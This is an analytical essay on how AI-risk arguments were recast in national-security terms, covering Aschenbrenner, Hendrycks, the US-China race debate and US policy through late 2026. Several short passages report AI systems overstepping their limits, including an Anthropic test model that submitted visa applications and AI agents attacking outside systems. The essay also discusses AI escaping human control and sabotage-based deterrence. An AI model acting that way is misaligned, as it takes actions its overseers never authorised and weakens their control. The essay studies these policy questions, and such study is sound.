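Most of the technical and scientific texts treated humanity as the thing to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the 2023 statement as a warning of a threat to humanity. They put statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, in the same group but found that these statements used the language of risk. *Situational Awareness* was an exception because Aschenbrenner named the free world as the thing to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells judged, however, that he presented the United States, as the free world's representative,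 as being under threat from rivals such as China.

Government texts varied with the body that wrote them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in a 2019 report. In that report, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codes and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent and "regulation" 20.32 per cent.

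Across all 25 texts, the code "catastrophic" appeared together with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. People who wrote about catastrophe mostly discussed different remedies from people who wrote about enemies.

The commission's report also shows that a national framing of AI was well established in Washington five years before *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner applied that framing to superintelligence and brought it to readers in the AI safety community.

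The study cannot show how common each view is, because the two researchers chose the texts for their relevance and authority. They don't report checking whether a second person would code the passages the same way. Long government documents also contribute far more codes than a one-sentence statement. The study compares different authors at different times, so it cannot show that any of them changed their mind.

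Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom an author wants to protect than on how the author describes the threat and what measures follow. A government that fears bioweapons for national reasons might require AI developers to add safeguards, which would protect foreigners too. It might also make labs guard their model weights against China, which would keep the weights from terrorists as well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also see national action as a possible first step towards global agreement. But a government preoccupied with beating a rival might take less care and make agreement harder.

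They thank Futerman for comments on the article, so their reading of Aschenbrenner is not fully independent of Futerman's. This makes it more interesting that they disagree with Futerman, who had argued that the choice of what to protect was itself decisive.

### Conviction, translation or replacement

An author who used to write about humanity and now writes about America may believe that a victory for the free world is the best way to protect everyone. The author may instead still be trying to protect humanity, but making the argument in terms that officials accept. Or the author may now care more about the nation's position than about humanity's survival.

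These explanations predict different behaviour. An author acting from conviction should say much the same to every audience, and should change course if persuaded that an American victory would not protect the rest of the world. A translator should give different audiences different reasons but recommend the same measures to all of them. An author who has replaced the aim of protecting humanity with that of protecting the nation should stand by the national plan even after admitting that it makes a global catastrophe more likely.

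Conviction best explains Aschenbrenner's national-security framing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said that what was at stake was "whether liberal democracy survives". Patel's audience includes many people who are not officials, but the interview took place around the time Aschenbrenner published the essays, so the remark may have been part of the same campaign. *The Project* provides better evidence. In it, he says he had spent the previous year discussing a government AGI project with friends in San Francisco, most of whom found the idea surprising. If he had only been translating his concerns into terms for officials, he would not have needed to talk that way to his friends.

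He also wants democracies to win for a reason that extends beyond Americans. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right. He wants societies to be able to experiment and correct their mistakes, which a dictator with superintelligence could make impossible for everyone.

Some of this could still be translation into language that officials understand. He predicts that once superintelligence becomes a matter of national security, "the men and women in DC" will want the government in command. An author who expects officials to think in national terms has a reason to write in those terms. But he also recommends the national plan, which goes beyond translation.

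It is harder to say whether he once thought differently. His background in effective altruism and at OpenAI is little evidence of how he ranked humanity and the free world at the time. The change he does describe is in his view of government's role. He had generally opposed heavy state involvement in technology, and made an exception for AGI only after he joined an AI lab.

Hendrycks left a clearer record. He took nuclear cooperation as his model in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, and nuclear deterrence in 2025. His recommendations changed a great deal, but he and his co-authors still feared losing control of AI. Mazarr quotes their warning that it could "slip free of human oversight".

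Hendrycks probably hasn't replaced humanity with the nation as the thing to be protected. A strategist who put American power above humanity's survival would be unlikely to design a system in which China could sabotage an American bid for superintelligence. It is more plausible that he translated his concern for humanity into the language of national security, because he was writing with two technology executives for readers in government. But he may instead have decided that states respond more reliably to threats than to appeals for cooperation. His two co-authors may also have had different aims.

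A more recent example shows how little a text can reveal about motive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at organisations that study AI policy, consider the danger that frightened rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States. They suggest that the country could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This measure would reassure the whole world, but they justify it by its benefit to Americans. Someone putting a concern for humanity into national-security terms would argue this way, and so would someone who cared only about American security and found the reasoning sound.

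From the 2023 statement, which he signed, to his 2026 essays, Amodei has feared both uncontrolled AI and dictatorship, so his record does not fit a one-way change. The balance between those fears changed as AI became more capable, which suggests that he was responding to events rather than changing loyalties.

Not everyone in the field moved from protecting humanity to protecting the nation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by six researchers, presents a plan to save humanity from an AI catastrophe. Under the plan, superintelligence is delayed until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. States also enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could presumably destroy the others' AI computers. This method resembles MAIM, but its stated purpose is humanity's survival, so support for deterrence does not show whom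 an author wants to protect.

The most useful evidence would come from cases in which the two aims conflict. Suppose a joint project with China would halve the risk of extinction without making dictatorship any more likely, but would end the American lead. An author who wanted the lead only to protect humanity should accept the project. Aschenbrenner's public arguments do not settle whether he would, because he rejects international agreements as unstable. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask him to assume that the agreement worked.

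## Is there a race, and does talk of one create it?

Aschenbrenner's plan makes sense only if the United States has a rival. People who say the United States and China are in a race may mean that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that it could get there first if it tried. Critics argue that American talk of a race makes China more likely to try. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advocates of racing commonly assert that China would race whatever the United States did, and conclude that diplomacy is not worth trying.

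### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has for years criticised talk of a race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of such talk separately from those of an actual race. In a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He does think American companies are racing to AGI, as he argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

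One of his co-authors sets out the evidence about China's aims in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.
- The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
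- China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.
- The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need.
- Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they doubt that larger language models will lead to it.

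The lack of pooled computing power is the best evidence on this list. A government can leave its real aims out of a published plan, but it would struggle to hide the transfer of most of its companies' chips to one project.

China competes hard in AI generally. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and UTS (2025) put China's share of global AI patent filings at over 70 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. An industrial strategy would produce patents and bank finance anyway. The travel advice is more suggestive of a race, because it implies that Beijing thinks its researchers know things worth protecting. The historian Ferguson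 (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers.

Chinese companies have more ambitious plans than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs gets the impression that these companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If that is right, one of them could start an intelligence explosion without expecting to, even if the Chinese government had not decided to race.

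### Who spread the story

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as "power brokers" between the United States and China. According to Transformer's summary of the paper's history of the race story, American alarm began with China's 2017 plan, and companies soon made use of that alarm. That year Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

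*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, warns that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. Eric Schmidt, one of its three authors, had chaired the national commission that warned of China's progress in 2021. Alexandr Wang, another of the three, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement two months before the paper appeared, telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

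People near the AI safety community also did much to spread the story. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, served on Schmidt's commission and later worked at the White House, where he was among the officials behind the October 2022 chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that shaped the policy, including RAND. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a change in this work's aim during 2021 and 2022, from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to keeping China from reaching AGI first. The national framing therefore reached policy through safety-minded officials two years before *Situational Awareness*.

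*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that critics say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. Commercial interests explain some of its promoters better than others. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop those sales, yet both say their policy would help America win. A commercial interest is a good reason to distrust what a company says about China, but the company may still be right, and only evidence from China can show whether it is.

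### What the two governments said in autumn 2026

Columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing dismissed the warnings from American labs that autumn as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

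In September, however, China published a new version of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation promoting international talks on AI safety, praised the framework in a Chinese interview by Zhang (2026), *If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?*. He urged the two countries to agree on red lines, starting with ways to detect and report accidents.

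In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs reports, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some may read the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down.

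The essay gives some support to both sides. It suggests that people close to the Chinese leadership have noticed superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner predicted would happen before China competed in earnest. It also suggests that they see it as a danger to China as well as its rivals, the belief that makes a treaty possible.

Trump and Xi met that September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls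 for safety cooperation* (2026) stressed Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither promise would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that the two countries still disagreed over AI chips and export controls.

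Some American analysts distrust such talks. CNAS (2025) argued that Washington's focus on catastrophic risk was counterproductive, because it let China offer other countries a more hopeful vision of AI even though China's own safety culture was more dangerous. A government that wanted to win could also praise safety to slow its rival. The talks are therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits, but they contradict the claim that it would refuse to discuss them.

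### Whether China could get there first

Amodei estimated in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, not each country's total computing power, but funding also suggests an American lead. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

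Chinese developers are closer to American ones than you would expect from their hardware. This is partly because they use it efficiently and partly, if the American agencies are right, because they distil American models, though distillation cannot put them ahead. Chips may also matter more once AI does the research. If China had equally good models but a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, and a gap of a few months might widen quickly.

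China is unlikely to reach superintelligence first on its present course, though stolen weights or more chips could change that. A reader of *China won't win the AI race* found it strange that Washington had relaxed its chip controls, which seemed to be the main constraint on China. The reader also thought China had a better chance in industrial automation, where a win would be less decisive but might still shift the balance of power.

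Aschenbrenner can accept most of this. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China would have "a clear path to being competitive" once it "wakes up to AGI". His claim is about what China would do after that, so evidence that Beijing has not yet taken AGI seriously does not refute him, though it does raise the question of what might change Beijing's mind.

### How talk could start a race

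The security dilemma explains how two governments that would both rather not race can end up racing:

1. American leaders say that their country must win, and restrict China's access to chips.
2. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the Americans want to be safe or to dominate. The same data centre can serve either purpose, so they plan for domination.
3. Within China, people who want to concentrate on useful applications or on safety lose arguments to people who want to catch up.
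4. The government puts more money, chips and secrecy into frontier AI.
5. American officials, who cannot read Chinese intentions either, take this as proof that they were right, and speed up.

Some evidence supports the third step. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

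The fourth step has more support, but the evidence is about reactions to chip controls rather than speeches. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Amodei's plan depends on chip controls, so if actions provoke China more than words do, his policy may do more to start a race than Aschenbrenner's essays.

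Ó hÉigeartaigh's two main claims are also in tension. American companies have talked of a race since 2017, and the chip controls date from 2022. If China is still not racing for superintelligence, then years of provocation have not had the predicted effect. He could answer that the talk only recently became official policy and that the Five-Year Plan's line about AGI is an early sign of China's response. That is possible, but his claim that talk of a race creates one would then still be a prediction.

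Nuclear history offers limited support to the sceptics. Kroenig, of the Atlantic Council, argues that arms races driven by action and reaction are usually unlikely, though he warned that the United States, Russia and China might be entering one. Edelman and Miller (2022), in *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control*, argue that American restraint in modernising nuclear weapons did not lead rivals to hold back. Restraint may therefore not be enough to prevent a race, but threats could still do harm, because a rival with its own reasons to build may build faster when it is frightened.

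### The German bomb and the missile gap

Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describe two cases in which the United States raced an opponent that was not racing.

In June 1942, Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Its experts expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. Belfield and Ruhl think the Americans, who started their own programme out of fear of a Nazi bomb, were "surely right" to sprint given what they knew in 1942.

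The decision to continue the Manhattan Project is harder to defend on those grounds. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had money, momentum and other uses, including the war with Japan. A national AGI project could also continue after the reason for starting it had gone.

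In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, was among those who urged the United States to catch up. A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 found the Soviet Union had four, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Officials had sidelined doubts from the army and navy, and they kept the true figure secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to catch up hastened the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

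Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet missiles. A similar bluff could be easier with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily trying to match the fake ones.

Both cases show that fear can lead a country to overestimate a rival. They are more mixed as evidence that a race creates its own opponent. Germany never reacted to the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union did, and it built its bomb sooner because its spies enabled it to copy the American one. The United States gave its rival both a reason to compete and the means to do so. Chinese companies that distil American models benefit from American progress in much the same way, regardless of what Beijing thinks of the rhetoric.

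Belfield and Ruhl also chose two false alarms as examples, but governments have missed real threats too. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than General Groves had expected.

### How much a rival's silence proves

Supporters of a national project reply that a government racing in secret would not say so. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that China has a hidden programme. If it had one, there might be a 70 per cent chance of hearing nothing about superintelligence in its official plans. If it had none, the chance might be 95 per cent. Once the plans turn out to be silent, the suspicion should fall only to

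(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16 per cent.

The absence of pooled computing power is stronger evidence against a hidden programme because it is harder to fake. If a hidden programme had only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding such signs, the same calculation would reduce the probability of one to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the two sides should argue more about where the chips go than about what Chinese officials write.

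The supporters also reply that waiting for proof could be fatal, because an intelligence explosion might take months while secure data centres take years to build. This is a strong argument for preparing early, especially for a country whose lead is less than a year, but a much weaker one for announcing a race. The United States can improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and protect its labs without declaring that it aims to dominate the world, though Hendrycks and Khoja would warn that very heavy protection can look like the start of a secret project.

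Rendall and colleagues suggest also looking at whether leading countries treat AI with the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They did not see this in China, and they thought Washington's decision to let some advanced Nvidia chips go there showed that the United States was not consistently racing either.

### What should change people's minds

| Claim | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
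|---|---|---|
| China is trying to get there first | Beijing moves companies' best chips into one closed project, and leading researchers stop publishing | Beijing lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, or limits automated AI research at its own companies |
| China could get there first | Chinese factories make top-quality chips in large numbers, and a Chinese lab takes the lead without copying | The gap widens as AI does more of the research |
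| American talk makes China more likely to try | Chinese officials cite American threats when they expand frontier projects, and ease off after reassurance | Chinese spending and secrecy follow their own schedule whatever Washington says |

A closed project with pooled chips should change the views of Ó hÉigeartaigh's side most, since his co-author calls centralised computing necessary for any serious state effort. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect any treaty with China to last, so inspections should change his side's views most.

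The claim about provocation is the hardest to test. Washington loosened its chip controls, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that it then imposed new curbs around the time of the November summit. Researchers could look for changes in Beijing's behaviour after each decision. But a chip sale both reassures China and gives it more computing power, so a faster Chinese programme afterwards could mean either that reassurance had failed or that the extra computing power had sped up the work.

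## What the US government has taken up from these arguments

In the summer of 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI and argued that this would make AGI safer. Futerman predicted that a government racing to build AGI would neglect safety. Both predictions can now be compared with more than two years of government decisions.

It is hard to tell whether any of these texts influenced the government, because officials who acted after an essay appeared may never have read it. Better evidence would be a citation in an official document, an author among the drafters, an official's account of what changed their mind, or a policy so specific that officials are unlikely to have thought of it independently. The October 2022 chip controls have one such link, since Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk, was among the officials behind them. No equally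 clear link has come to light for the main decisions since 2024.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. In the first, MeriTalk reported, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the project to have top priority in defence supply. The commission left out the parts of Aschenbrenner's Project that he thought would make it safer than private competition, such as an official chain of command over the labs and the option of delaying for safety.

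The commission offered little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as AI beyond anything China had created, which would be a reason to race only if China were close behind. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, drew on history rather than evidence of Beijing's plans when he told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon.

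Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed their community for the recommendation, because many important people had read *Situational Awareness*. Ivanka Trump, for example, had publicly recommended the essay that September. But Altman had already warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, so the commissioners could have got both the phrase and the fear elsewhere. The commissioners' drafts, or interviews with their staff, might show whether the essay influenced them.

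Axios (2025) reported that there was wide support in both parties for outcompeting China, and that neither Congress nor the new administration planned much regulation of AI companies. Congress has not set up the programme.

### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had passed off censorship and regulation as national security.

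Both institutes kept testing models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the British one launched a £15 million programme of alignment research that July. Their work therefore changed less than one would expect from their new names. Futerman had feared that a national framing would undermine safety tests, but the tests may have survived partly because officials could describe them as national security work.

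No public evidence connects either decision to Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks. The new US administration disliked its predecessor's AI policy, which is enough to explain the American decision.

### Security as an argument against regulation

By 2025, American leaders were citing the AI race as a reason to oppose regulation. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law. Supporters had said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.

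Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor, does not dispute that AI raises security problems. He asks whether deregulation solves them, and argues that it would do so only if three assumptions were true:

- **Moving faster gives a lasting lead.** He replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months.
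- **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.** He replies that it exposes the country to cyberattacks and mass-produced propaganda in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

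His last reply is the best, because a terrorist who gets help from an American model endangers Americans, whoever is winning the race. The performance gap figure is less persuasive, because test scores bunch together as models approach full marks, and a government may treat a narrow lead as a reason to hurry. The car industry is also a poor comparison for anyone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage, since no carmaker expected to win permanently by getting to market first.

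Abiri's criticism applies better to politicians and companies than to Aschenbrenner, who thought regulation was too slow for an intelligence explosion but wanted much more state control. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Technology companies had made similar claims since 2017, so they did not need Aschenbrenner's essays to make the argument.

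### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that compared a new programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, to use AI to speed up scientific research. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes this as the language Aschenbrenner predicted without the institutions he predicted.

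The order set up a programme to do science with AI, whereas Aschenbrenner's Project would build superintelligence under guard. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, presents the mission as part of a struggle to take control of science from bureaucrats and an expert "priesthood". One of her examples is that most scientists ridiculed the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Little of her argument depends on Chinese AI.

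"Manhattan Project" has become a common name for any large, urgent programme, so its appearance in an executive order is poor evidence that the drafters borrowed from Aschenbrenner. A provision for delaying training during an intelligence explosion would be much better evidence, because few other people were proposing such a delay.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Aschenbrenner's forecast came closest to being right about defence contracting. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, and its Claude became the first AI model authorised for use on classified networks.

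The government's relationship with Anthropic broke down in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), describes two court rulings with different outcomes. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

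The government's argument resembles Aschenbrenner's objection to letting a chief executive command a weapon. An army has good reason to worry if a supplier can change how the army's equipment behaves. But Aschenbrenner expected the state to bring the labs into a national project, and this designation pushed one of the leading labs away.

The dispute supports Futerman more directly, since the government put military freedom of action above a developer's safeguards. But those safeguards concerned how people would use AI and would not have prevented an AI from escaping control, so the dispute does not show how the government would respond to a warning about loss of control.

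It also shows no sign of being influenced by any text from in or near the AI safety community. Armed forces have long disliked suppliers who tell them how to use what they buy, and the California court found a more immediate motive in the company's public criticism.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Critics outside the AI safety community object to letting either a company or the Pentagon settle such questions alone. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers and "AI safety" organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

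Khlaaf and West follow the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts in a democracy should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Because the United States was in a nuclear arms race at the time, they see no reason why a race with China should excuse AI from similar limits.

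They argue that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk has let developers replace established safety engineering with looser methods under the same names. A "safety case", for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use. They fear that the armed forces will therefore adopt unreliable AI, giving China weaknesses to exploit.

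This is a serious criticism of anyone who wants to rush general-purpose models into military use. But fear of extinction does not by itself lower the standard. If AI had a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be

0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 times

By Starr's standard, the government should forbid such a system. That limit no longer holds when officials compare the danger of their own AI with that of a rival's. A government that builds superintelligence because it fears China will do so first is using the reasoning that Khlaaf and West condemn.

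Khlaaf and West also treat "AI safety" as more united than it is. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence, within limits, while Yudkowsky wants to shut down the large training clusters. In the dispute with the Pentagon, an AI company asked for tighter limits than the government would accept. Khlaaf and West could answer that Congress should have set those limits, and that the dispute arose because it had not.

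### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). AI executives signed a voluntary accord with him at about the same time. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

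The order makes official language misleading as evidence of interest in superintelligence, because it applies the term "super intelligence" even to a chatbot that answers questions about tax. Anyone who repeated Futerman's word counts on government documents would find a surge in mentions of superintelligence in October 2026, mostly because of the new name.

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it coordinates federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Clayton said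 the force would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it would commission a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

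- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses that could be peaceful or harmful
- "model control and accountability"

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the Pentagon's technology chief will build a system for labs to give early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Trump has called the September accord only "morally binding".

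Aschenbrenner expected the national security state to get involved in AI, and Clayton, an intelligence chief, now leads domestic AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that the job covers broad questions of technology and economics. Clayton also has a background in financial regulation, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. His appointment brings AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies but does not give them command of the labs.

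The interest in "model control" is the best sign that the government has taken up a concern of the AI safety community, but recent events may explain that interest better than any essay. Stan reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and OpenAI's agents had caused more serious incidents earlier in the year. Safety researchers may still have influenced how officials understood those incidents, because people who have heard of misaligned AI are quicker to see an example of it. Officials' emails and briefing papers would help show whether they did.

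The Pentagon put the new term to more military use on 13 November, when it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley described the office's mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", which sounds like Aschenbrenner. However, the office gives soldiers AI tools and does not run a project to build AI far better than humans. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programmes will continue without interruption.

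### A request to pause

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet, and had told the government first. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

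If the report is right, a security agency asked the leading labs to stop a line of AI research, a request that does not fully fit either Aschenbrenner's or Futerman's view. Aschenbrenner can point out that the labs' discoveries had effectively become state secrets, but the companies were free to decline and had reported the weaknesses without being part of a government project. Futerman expected a security establishment to press for speed, but this agency asked for delay.

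The NSA was protecting codes, though, which did not require a belief in superintelligence. Around 1980 it had asked academic cryptographers to let it review their papers before publication. The request therefore does not show the influence of AI safety arguments or a willingness to slow AI in general. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued against slowing even this research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies.

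### Aschenbrenner's political forecasts so far

In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the Project, Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after "genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI" such as the autonomous hacking of critical systems. The table compares his main political predictions with what has happened.

| Prediction | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
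| Frightening demonstrations alarm officials | Largely: AI agents have attacked outside systems, and labs must answer to a White House task force |
| The national-security agencies become heavily involved | Partly, through contracts, the Anthropic dispute and the intelligence chief's new role |
| The leading labs merge | No |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No; private investors are paying |
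| The core researchers move to a secure site, between late 2026 and 2028 | No sign of this yet |
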